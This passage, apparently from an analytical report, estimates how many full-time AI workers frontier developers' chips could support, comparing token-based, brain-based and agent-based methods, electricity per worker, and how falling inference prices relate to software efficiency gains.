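| Raise f to 90% | 1.57 million | 15.7 million | 1.8× |
| Rent 5% of other users' chips | 1.58 million | 15.8 million | 1.8× |
| Rent 25% | 4.4 million | 44 million | 5.1× |
| Rent 25% and raise f to 90% | 5.1 million | 51 million | 5.9× |
| Rent all of them | 15.1 million | 151 million | 17× |

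Renting a twentieth of other users' chips adds as much capacity as ending most of the company's research. The increase in the last row is larger than the ninefold increase given earlier for using all the world's chips, because none of the rented chips are used for research.

Moving chips from research is probably faster than renting more, since the developer already controls them. Anthropic's accounts suggest how fast renting can be. Its compute costs rose 78%, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. Its capacity grew by less because of the high price of short-term compute. If Anthropic paid twice the usual rate for its $5 billion of short-term compute, capacity grew by about a third. At that pace, moving research chips would add more capacity in the first three months, but renting would overtake it within a year.

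Existing contracts make renting chips slower, because a developer often has to persuade a current user to give them up. Anthropic persuaded xAI to give up Colossus 1, which had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

Compute contracts can also make developers willing to sell capacity to competitors. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models, and that much of it isn't under long-term contract. But its compute commitments come to hundreds of billions of dollars. If a developer in that position lost its customers to a better system, it would still owe rent on its chips and would have a strong reason to let the winner use them.

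Money would limit how much a developer could rent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that rate, renting 25% of other users' chips, or 3.6 million H100e, would cost $62 billion a year. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and owed $70 billion over the next 12 months on existing commitments. Without any revenue, it could have paid for those commitments and a year of renting the chips, but not if the rental price had doubled.

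Rivals would bid for the same chips, and some of them own much of the supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. So far, competitors have still been willing to rent to each other. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, and xAI rented out a whole site.

The owners would still compare the rent with what their chips already earn. Epoch AI suggests that several years of better recommendations could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta. If half of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned produced $20 billion a year, those chips earned about $2 per H100e-hour. Meta would probably accept less than that to rent out its least useful chips, but would want much more for its most useful ones.

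Some chips wouldn't suit the new system. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, which made up about two thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025, and it would need time to adapt its software to the others. Anthropic already uses Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips, so it could rent from almost anyone. Older chips with little memory serve long sessions poorly. A US developer also probably couldn't rent the tenth of the world's compute that is in China.

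The harm from pausing research depends on how long the pause lasts. With the model already trained, output rises in proportion to f, so going from 50% to 90% gives the full 1.8-fold gain. But if the developer kept that split while training its next model, output would be proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 (with c equal to 1), about a third of what an even split would give. A pause of a few months may do little harm, while a pause of a year could leave the developer selling an outdated model.

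A company that used 90% of its compute for serving could still do some kinds of research. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the same week of July, or around 4% of all its compute if research took two thirds. Anthropic could have continued all of that work while using 90% of its chips to serve customers.

A developer might also choose to lower f, because a system that can do any remote job can do AI research too, which may make it more valuable inside the company than outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. If developers agreed to slow down together, this incentive would change. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures, including its compute allocation,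 to shift under such an agreement. Chips that researchers no longer needed could then serve customers, so a pause in AI development could increase the supply of AI labor for a time.

### When there is little left to rent

The option of renting other companies' chips becomes less valuable as the leading developers' share of the world total grows. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grows threefold. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

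**Share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ**

The developer's share of the world's compute reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It would reach 100% after about five and a half years, or about four if the world's compute grows only 2.7-fold a year, the rate projected for 2026. If all five leading developers grow at the same speed, their combined share would reach 100% even sooner, because it started at about 38%.

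The two companies seem to be on this path. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI expected both companies' computing power to grow about fourfold. That growth would give them almost 12 million H100e at the end of the year, or 27% of the roughly 44 million running, up from 18% a year earlier.

Once the leading developers use nearly all the chips, their compute can't grow faster than the world's. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to install four times as many H100e each year as the year before. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. The improvement was greater in 2025, when the amount of newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by 70%. At that rate of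 improvement, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Either rate fits Epoch AI's conclusion that capital spending would have to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $6 trillion and $9 trillion in 2029, compared with a gross world product of a little over $100 trillion today. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

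Slower growth in spending wouldn't stop the buildout. If the stock had just tripled in a year and spending then stayed flat while chips kept improving 30% a year, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after.

The best way to add AI workers therefore depends on when the human-level system arrives. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could in principle have added far more workers by renting chips than by cutting research. But if two developers were using 84% of the world's compute, renting the rest would add only about a fifth to their combined total. To expand quickly, each would then have to cut its own research or take chips from the other.

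## Converting serving capacity into numbers of workers

The last and most uncertain factor in the estimate is k, the number of tokens per second that match one worker. For the same OpenAI chips in the same month, Epoch AI estimated about 100,000 workers with one method and 80 million with another.

### Four methods

Forecasters have used four methods to decide how much computing makes up one worker.

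| Method | What one worker takes | Main assumption | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain operations | About 10¹⁵ operations per second | The AI needs as much computation as a brain | For a future system whose design is unknown |
| Human thought | About 240,000 tokens a day | An AI token is worth as much as a token of human thought | For a generous estimate |
| Timed tasks | The tokens an AI uses on tasks that people have also done | The job resembles the test tasks | For an existing model and a job with good test data |
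| Agents per chip | A share of one running session | An hour of an agent's time is worth a known amount of a person's | For comparing hardware, or planning a purchase |

The brain method needs no data from any AI model. This is a weakness for current models, because forecasters can estimate directly how many operations a model uses. Estimates of the brain's computation are also disputed. Cotra used 10¹⁶ operations per second and Karnofsky used 10¹⁴, so the choice between them can change the estimated number of workers a hundredfold.

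Counting tokens of human thought accounts for people thinking much more than they write or speak. But a model may need far more tokens than a person for one job and far fewer for another. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

Timed tasks are the best evidence for k because they measure what the model uses. Suitable tasks are hard to find. Most available measurements come from programming, and applying them to accounting or customer service is guesswork.

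Counting agents per chip accounts for memory and session length, which the other methods leave out. But it measures only how many sessions the hardware can run, so it still needs one of the other methods to determine how much work each session does.

### OpenAI's chips in October 2025

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At peak speed, those 480,000 H100e could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a model reach 5% to 30% of their peak, which left about 10²⁵ operations a day.

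GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, which required 100 to 600 billion operations. By this calculation, the chips could process 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage data gave a similar number. People sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter to cover companies that use OpenAI's models in their own products, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion, or 220 million tokens per second. That makes q about 460 tokens per second per H100e, close to the 400 in the original example.

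Epoch AI first converted these tokens into workers using the speed of human thought, which it estimated at about 380 words per minute. Over an eight-hour day, this comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

Epoch AI then used tests by METR, a research group that compares how people and AI models do on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

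| Method | Tokens per worker per day | k (tokens per second, averaged over 24 hours) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought | 240,000 | 2.8 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 9 | 24 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 2.7 million (implied) | 31 | 7 million |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 93 | 2.4 million |
| Brain operations | | | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range, so the human-thought method seems to have mainly affected the top of the interval. The k of 40 in the original example would give 5.5 million workers.

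The brain method gives a number about one-seventieth of the median. A budget of 10²⁵ operations a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Epoch AI put the difference at about 500-fold, but its own figures don't support that.

Part of the 70-fold difference comes from working hours. The brain calculation gives 100,000 brains running day and night, while the token methods count eight-hour days. With eight-hour days, the same operations would equal the work of about 350,000 people, and the median is still about 20 times as high. The median is therefore right only if GPT-5 can do a day's work with a twentieth of the operations a brain would use.

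The 19 trillion tokens came mostly from chat, and the same hardware produces fewer output tokens when it runs agents on long tasks. At the rates estimated earlier for agents that reuse their context, about 150 to 345 output tokens per second per H100e, the 480,000 chips would produce 6 to 14 trillion tokens a day. At 2.7 million tokens per worker, that is 2.3 to 5.3 million workers instead of 7 million. Those rates also come from racks newer than most of the hardware OpenAI had at the time, so even this range may be too high.

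By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had grown to about 1.74 million H100e. If 45% of them served users and nothing else changed, Epoch AI's median would rise to about 11 million workers.

### Two other estimates

Milkweed also used METR's results but converted them into chip time using prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did work that would have taken people 13 hours, or about $6 per hour of human work. That was about half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so Milkweed counted half an hour of H100 time per hour of human work. Epoch AI's median works out to about 0.2 hours.

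The result depends heavily on the rental price. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, $6 would buy three hours on an H100 instead of half an hour. But the price of using a model includes the developer's profit, so some of the $6 didn't pay for chips. Estimating chip time from tokens is safer when the data exist.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million workers, almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone. The essay defines a worker in nearly the same way as Epoch AI, as an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for eight hours a day, or 2.9 million tokens daily.

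The two totals match by coincidence. The essay counts 3.6 million chips for inference, 7.5 times as many as Epoch AI counted for OpenAI. But it assumes each chip produces about 190 tokens per second instead of 460, and it uses that output for only eight hours a day instead of 24. Together these assumptions reduce output by a factor of about seven. The essay's starting figure of 6 million chips worldwide is also too low, since about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

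### How many agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted agents instead of tokens. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied the result by the number of agents one GB300 can run at the same time. The agents use models such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

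Counting memory makes sense because it is probably the scarcest part and AI chips use nearly all of it. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers bought more than 90% of the memory supply by value in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. A frontier agent therefore takes up 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound because it assumes that agents run on cheap models.

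Sales data offer a rough check. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy about 137 million H100e from 2025 through 2027, equal to about 54 million GB300s. Each chip would then have to run 35 of the 1.9 billion agents. That is plausible, because eight B300s ran 384 DeepSeek agents, or 48 per chip, in tests by Quilici and colleagues. The frontier range is equivalent to 0.6 to 3 agents per chip.

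The number of agents a chip can serve depends on how long their sessions are. Requests in Artificial Analysis' hardware test average 27,000 tokens and reach about 131,000. Real coding sessions can be much longer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that one request in 20 had more than 404,000 tokens. If memory is the limit, a chip that can hold 48 sessions of one length can hold only 16 that are three times as long.

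Agents are also hard to count as individuals. Shiller, in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that AI systems aren't tied to particular hardware and that operators can copy them or split one into several. One model on one group of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller's median case has hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, mostly companions and personal assistants. A companion that talks to its user for half an hour a day needs little hardware and doesn't do a worker's job, so this figure can't be read as a number of workers.

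### Why agent-hours are not output

An agent can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40:

**168 ÷ 40 = 4.2**

Li and Bye use this ratio to convert the number of agents into the number of full-time employees who would work the same hours. The 33 to 171 million frontier agents could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million employees, and the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents could work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

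These figures measure time, and Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people and that their work varies in quality. An agent's speed and the number of tokens it needs determine how much it gets done in an hour. At 20 tokens per second, an agent writes 72,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, as in METR's tests, the agent needs 1.4 to 14 hours to do it.

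| Agent's speed | Tokens written per hour | Agent time for one hour of human work | Workers matched by one agent running all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 72,000 | 1.4 to 14 hours | 0.3 to 3 |
| 60 tokens per second | 216,000 | 28 minutes to 4.6 hours | 0.9 to 9 |
| 180 tokens per second | 648,000 | 9 minutes to 1.5 hours | 2.7 to 27 |

If the 1.9 billion agents wrote 20 tokens per second and needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did, they would do the work of 0.6 to 5.7 billion people, not the hours-based estimate of 8 billion. At 60 tokens per second, 33 to 171 million frontier agents would do the work of 30 million to 1.6 billion people, which might be more than the hours-based estimate for them.

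Agents also stop writing to run programs, search files or wait for tests. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, these delays last up to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second. At 60 tokens per second, a typical request of 413 tokens takes about 7 seconds to write, so a 1-second delay lowers the average speed to about 52 tokens per second.

On longer tasks, agents can spend most of their time waiting. Milkweed quotes figures from RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, in which agents wrote about 499,000 tokens in each eight-hour run, or only 17 tokens per second, probably because many of the experiments took a long time. While an agent waits, the chips can serve other agents if they have enough memory to hold the waiting session, so the hardware isn't necessarily wasted.

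The 4.2 ratio also differs from the convention behind k, which averages a working day's tokens over 24 hours. That convention assumes agents work nights but not weekends, so its ratio is 24 ÷ 8, or 3. Including weekends would raise any estimate made with k by 40%. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would become 9.8 million, provided there was enough work for them at weekends.

### Watts per worker

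Electricity per worker follows from the same estimate. OpenAI's data centers needed about 1.1 kW of IT power per H100e, from Epoch AI's conversion of the company's disclosed capacity into chips. The 480,000 H100e in the October 2025 estimate therefore needed about 0.53 GW:

**0.53 GW ÷ 7 million workers = about 75 watts per worker**

A billion AI workers, roughly the number of knowledge workers in the world, would need 75 GW of IT power at 75 watts each. Cooling and electrical losses would raise this to 90 to 105 GW. If developers used only half their chips to serve customers, the whole fleet would need twice as much. For comparison, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use about 30 GW at full load, including cooling.

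The uncertainty in the number of workers carries over to the electricity.

| Workers on OpenAI's 480,000 serving H100e | Watts per worker | IT power for a billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million (top of the interval) | 1.8 | 1.8 GW |
| 7 million (median) | 75 | 75 GW |
| 400,000 (bottom of the interval) | 1,300 | 1,300 GW |

A billion AI workers would need nearly 40% of the world's electricity at the bottom of the interval, but less than the capacity of two large nuclear reactors at the top. Anyone who uses the 75-watt figure to argue that power will or won't limit AI labor should also show the other rows.

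*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 650 watts per worker including cooling, almost nine times the 75-watt figure. Nearly all of the difference comes from its assumptions of lower output per chip and an eight-hour workday. A forecaster who uses 650 watts for agents that work around the clock would overestimate the electricity they need about threefold.

The watts per worker also depend on the hardware. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many DeepSeek agents per megawatt as the older H200. NVIDIA sells both, and "up to" means the best case, but the newer racks clearly run more agents per megawatt. The comparison comes from the Artificial Analysis test, which counts the power drawn by the chips and their memory but not by the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. An H100 rated at 700 watts needs 1.7 to 2.0 kW at the site,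 so a megawatt of chip power could support two and a half to three times as many agents as a megawatt of site power.

New chips should keep lowering the power needed per worker. Dean expected the power needed per H100e to fall from 750 watts in 2025 to 550 in 2027, which would cut the power per worker from 75 watts to 55. If energy efficiency instead improves by 40% a year, as it has recently, each worker would need about 38 watts after two years. Both figures would be higher if developers switched to models that use more computation per worker.

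### Errors that inflate the count

Estimates often assume that every chip serves users. Milkweed's 8 million hours of work per hour is the theoretical maximum if all of Nvidia's chips ran only inference. The counts of 33 to 171 million agents and 1.9 billion agents also assume that all of the hardware runs agents. When Li and Bye estimate what the agents could earn, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. They call this conservative, and it is below the share that OpenAI or Anthropic uses for serving. But 20% may fit the world's whole stock of chips better than those companies' shares would, because many chips do other kinds of work.

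With 20% of the hardware serving customers, the range falls to between 7 and 34 million frontier agents. Some of the chips also won't be running by the end of 2027. If 80% are, 5 to 27 million agents would be serving customers, working as many hours as 22 to 115 million full-time employees, compared with the headline range of 140 to 700 million.

Agents and tokens are also easy to mistake for workers. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, reports up to 130,000 tokens per second from one chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro. This counts every token the system handles, including text that agents have sent before. In the median requests that SemiAnalysis recorded, only about one token in 214 was output. At that ratio, the chip produces about 600 output tokens per second, enough for 15 workers if k is 40. Treating all 130,000 tokens as output would give 3,250 workers.

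Usage totals can mislead in the same way. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading earlier text, so they did much less than five times the work that people did.

Another form of this mistake is to apply the 4.2 ratio to an estimate that already includes night work. In the original example, k is an average over 24 hours and the result is 4 million workers. Adding weekends raises that to 5.6 million. Multiplying the 4 million by 4.2 instead gives almost 17 million, because it counts the nights twice.

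Failed attempts use tokens too. The costs that Milkweed cites from METR are for successful runs, more than 80% of which cost less than a tenth of what a person would. But someone has to pay for the unsuccessful runs as well. If an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success:

**Tokens per finished task = tokens per attempt ÷ success rate**

At a success rate of 50%, each finished task takes twice as many tokens, so the estimate falls from 7 million workers to 3.5 million. This assumes that someone notices the failures. If a person spends six minutes checking each attempt at an hour's work, checking the attempted work of 7 million workers would take 700,000 people working full-time. The net gain would be 2.8 million workers, 40% of the original estimate.

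However, a success rate doesn't measure how much effort the work took. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, the best agent in early 2026 completed 72.7% of tasks and people completed 72.4%. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites research showing that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task, and that later steps could take three times as long as earlier ones. It also suggests that an agent might be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code or reports. A forecaster who measures k on code and applies it to office software would greatly overestimate the number of workers.

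A job usually mixes tasks that need few tokens with tasks that need many, so the forecaster has to average token use across tasks before converting it to workers. Suppose half of a job's hours go to tasks at the low end of the METR range and half to tasks at the high end. A day's work then takes an average of 4.4 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would match 4.3 million workers. Averaging the worker counts for the two ends of the range, 24 million and 2.4 million, gives 13 million, which is three times too many.

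Tasks that an AI can't do have no value of k, because no number of tokens is enough. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers covers only the tasks that AI could do at the time, and current models still fall short on many real jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees. If an AI can do 60% of the work in a job, 7 million worker-equivalents could do that share for about 11.7 million people. Those people would still have to do the other 40%, which is enough full-time work for about 4.7 million of them.

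## Allowing for software that does more work on the same chips

The worker counts above are based on fixed values of q and k, but developers keep improving both, so the same chips can support more workers each year. Software improvements seem to multiply the work a fixed fleet can do at a given level of ability by roughly 3.5 each year, though the evidence is consistent with anything from a small gain to about ninefold. The price of the same work has fallen faster, by about 13-fold a year on one prominent estimate. Forecasters who use that price decline as the software gain will overestimate the number of AI workers.

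### What raises q and what lowers k

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A smaller model reaches the same level | Raises q, because each token takes less arithmetic and less memory traffic |
| Developers store the weights in fewer bits (quantization) | Raises q, because the chips fetch less data per token |
| Serving software improves, for example through speculative decoding | Raises q |
| The model needs less reasoning to reach an answer | Lowers k |
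| The model fails less often | Lowers k |

Smaller models catch up with larger ones quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, can also raise output substantially. In Epoch AI's basic model, a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 to 100 users produces about 109,000 tokens per second with 4-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, the rack would have to fetch twice as much data for each pass and produce only about 56,000.

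On the other side of the ratio, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 80% lowers k by more than a third.

Some changes raise both the speed at which chips produce tokens and the number of tokens each task needs. If a smaller model writes five times as fast on the same chips but needs twice as many tokens per task, the number of workers rises 2.5-fold. Judging by the price per token alone would give a fivefold increase, so the cost of a whole task is the better guide.

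### How quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report from September, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated how fast this cost has fallen since 2023. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, including FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and a set of chess puzzles. For each score and date, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reached the score. The average cost fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold drop.

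| What the estimate covers | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Games of skill | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A given level, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Costs don't always fall steadily. FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). The best-known example from the study shows an unusually fast fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

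Other studies give different rates, partly because they measure different prices. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token at a fixed score fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that newer reasoning models use more tokens for each answer, so they measured the price of whole benchmark runs. They found falls of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which also uses cost per task, gives a fall of about 30-fold for the year to August 2026.

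Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller decline. Across all models on sale, the posted price per token at constant capability fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall in 2026. Zhu counts every listing equally, while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest option. For 56 models with 2025 usage data, giving more weight to the most-used models increased the estimated decline from about 7-fold to more than 20-fold a year. Zhu can't test Epoch AI's result for whole tasks because the study's data on tokens per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs.

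Zhu also found signs that some benchmark questions had leaked into training data. Dropping six suspect benchmarks reduced the estimated fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year under one of the study's methods. Leaks could affect Epoch AI's estimate too, since a small model trained on similar questions may match a large one on the test but not on real work. Benchmarks also omit the cost of checking real work, so a reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished work to fall more slowly.

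### Why the price fall overstates the software gain

The price of a task depends on how much computing it takes, what that computing costs, and the seller's margin:

**Price per task = H100e-hours per task × cost per H100e-hour ÷ (1 − margin)**

Only the first term, which is proportional to k ÷ q, affects how many workers a fixed fleet can support.

The cost per H100e-hour falls when chips deliver more computing per dollar. A forecast of S already includes that gain, because a better chip counts as more H100e. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips every year, its software stays the same, and a dollar buys 30% more computing in the second year. The second year's chips can do 1.3 times as much work as the first year's, and the cost of each task falls by a factor of 1.3. Multiplying the growth in H100e by the fall in cost gives 1.69, which counts the better chips twice.

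Sellers can cut prices by accepting lower margins, even if their chips can do no more work than before. A seller with costs of 30 cents per task can lower its price from $1 to 50 cents by cutting its margin from 70% to 40%. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that sellers with spare capacity have even priced inference below marginal cost to win customers. Rising chip rents, by contrast, can hide a software gain by keeping prices up.

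Gundlach and colleagues separated these effects by looking at open models. Any company can run an open model, so competition should keep margins low. The table applies their approach to GPQA Diamond and to AIME, a set of competition math problems, using only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
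| Price fall, open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Margins (all models ÷ open models) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better chips | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Software (open models ÷ better chips) | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues report software gains closer to 3.2 because they assume that chip costs fall 30% a year. The finding they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. With that correction, the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from about 1.7 to 7.4. Of their benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, is the closest to an actual job. Its price fell 4.7-fold a year, but the sample is so small that the interval includes the possibility of no fall.

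The chip factor could be somewhat higher than 1.3. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's 13-fold fall becomes 10-fold after removing the effect of better chips. Dividing that by the margin factors of 1.2 and 2.5 leaves a software gain of about 4-fold to 9-fold. This range is rough because the margin factors come from an earlier period and from only two benchmarks. Zhu's 1.7-fold fall would be only about 1.3-fold after removing the effect of better chips.

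In the original example, a million H100e supported 4 million workers. Suppose the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds quarterly chip sales are growing, while o and f stay the same.

| Annual software factor | Growth in workers per year | Workers after one year | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 2.5× | 10 million | 3.5 years |
| 3.5 (open models) | 8.8× | 35 million | 1.5 years |
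| 9 (top of the rough range) | 22.5× | 90 million | 1 year |
| 13 (the whole price fall, used by mistake) | 32.5× | 130 million | 11 months |

The error compounds, so if the true software factor is 3.5, using 13 makes the estimate nearly four times too high after one year and 14 times too high after two.

The 13-fold fall in price is the right number for a forecaster who starts with a budget in dollars, because the same budget buys 13 times as much of the same work a year later, whatever caused the fall. Greenblatt bases his estimate of the first AI experts on OpenAI's spending, so he can reasonably use falling prices to project how many the same budget could run later. A developer with a fixed fleet of chips benefits only from the part of the fall that comes from better software.

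Li's Inference Performance Index already includes the extra 1.8-fold gain for agents, so anyone who measures chips with it may need a smaller software factor. Gundlach and colleagues removed only the general improvement in chips, so their 3.5 may still include some of that extra gain. If it includes all of it, the software factor to use with the index is 3.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.9. Total growth is then about ninefold a year with either measure of chips, whereas multiplying the index's 4.6-fold growth by 3.5 would give 16-fold by counting the extra gain twice.

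### Yesterday's ability and the best available model

The best model can become more expensive to run even as the cost of a fixed ability falls. On the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their illustration, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one.

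The size of this effect varies by task. Holding the cost of running the test constant cut the measured rate of progress on GPQA Diamond by about half. It made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because better training improved those scores without requiring more inference. Posted prices also vary widely by model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists input prices from $0.01 per million tokens for Liquid's small models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro.

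Suppose the first system that can do a whole job is expensive to run, as Ord and Greenblatt think it might be. If it needs ten times as many tokens as the model in the original example, k is 400 and a million H100e support 400,000 workers. With yearly growth of 3.5-fold from software and 2.5-fold from chips, there would be 3.5 million workers after one year and about 31 million after two. A forecaster who applied the same growth to the original 4 million workers would predict 35 million after one year, which is ten times too many because the model in the original example couldn't do the whole job.

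The number of AI workers might grow faster than this in the first year. Epoch AI found that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, faster than the 20- to 50-fold that Greenblatt considered. But Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price would come from losing that premium, and the number of workers would grow more slowly than the price fell.

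### More use and longer reasoning

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that making a resource cheaper to use tends to increase total consumption of it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies his argument to AI inference. Whether efficiency reduces the demand for chips depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Let G be the factor by which software cuts the computing needed per task, and suppose that prices fall by the same factor. If a 1% lower price leads buyers to order e% more work, then:

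**Total computing demanded changes by a factor of G^(e − 1)**

With G at 3.5, buyers need about half as much computing if e is 0.5, the same amount if e is 1, and nearly twice as much if e is 1.5.

Spending has risen steeply while prices have fallen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, which also reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply. This suggests but doesn't prove that e is above 1, since Anthropic spends much of that money on research, and customers bought more partly because the models improved. *AI Token Futures Market* describes spare capacity, which is evidence against an e above 1 but is hard to reconcile with the rise in chip rents in 2026.

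Increased use fills the capacity that better software frees, but it doesn't reduce the number of AI workers a fleet of chips can support. Hardware can therefore remain the binding constraint even as the AI workforce grows several-fold a year.

Longer reasoning does reduce the number, because it raises k. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell greatly, but the cost of running a typical model on a benchmark stayed flat or rose because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high reasoning setting on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

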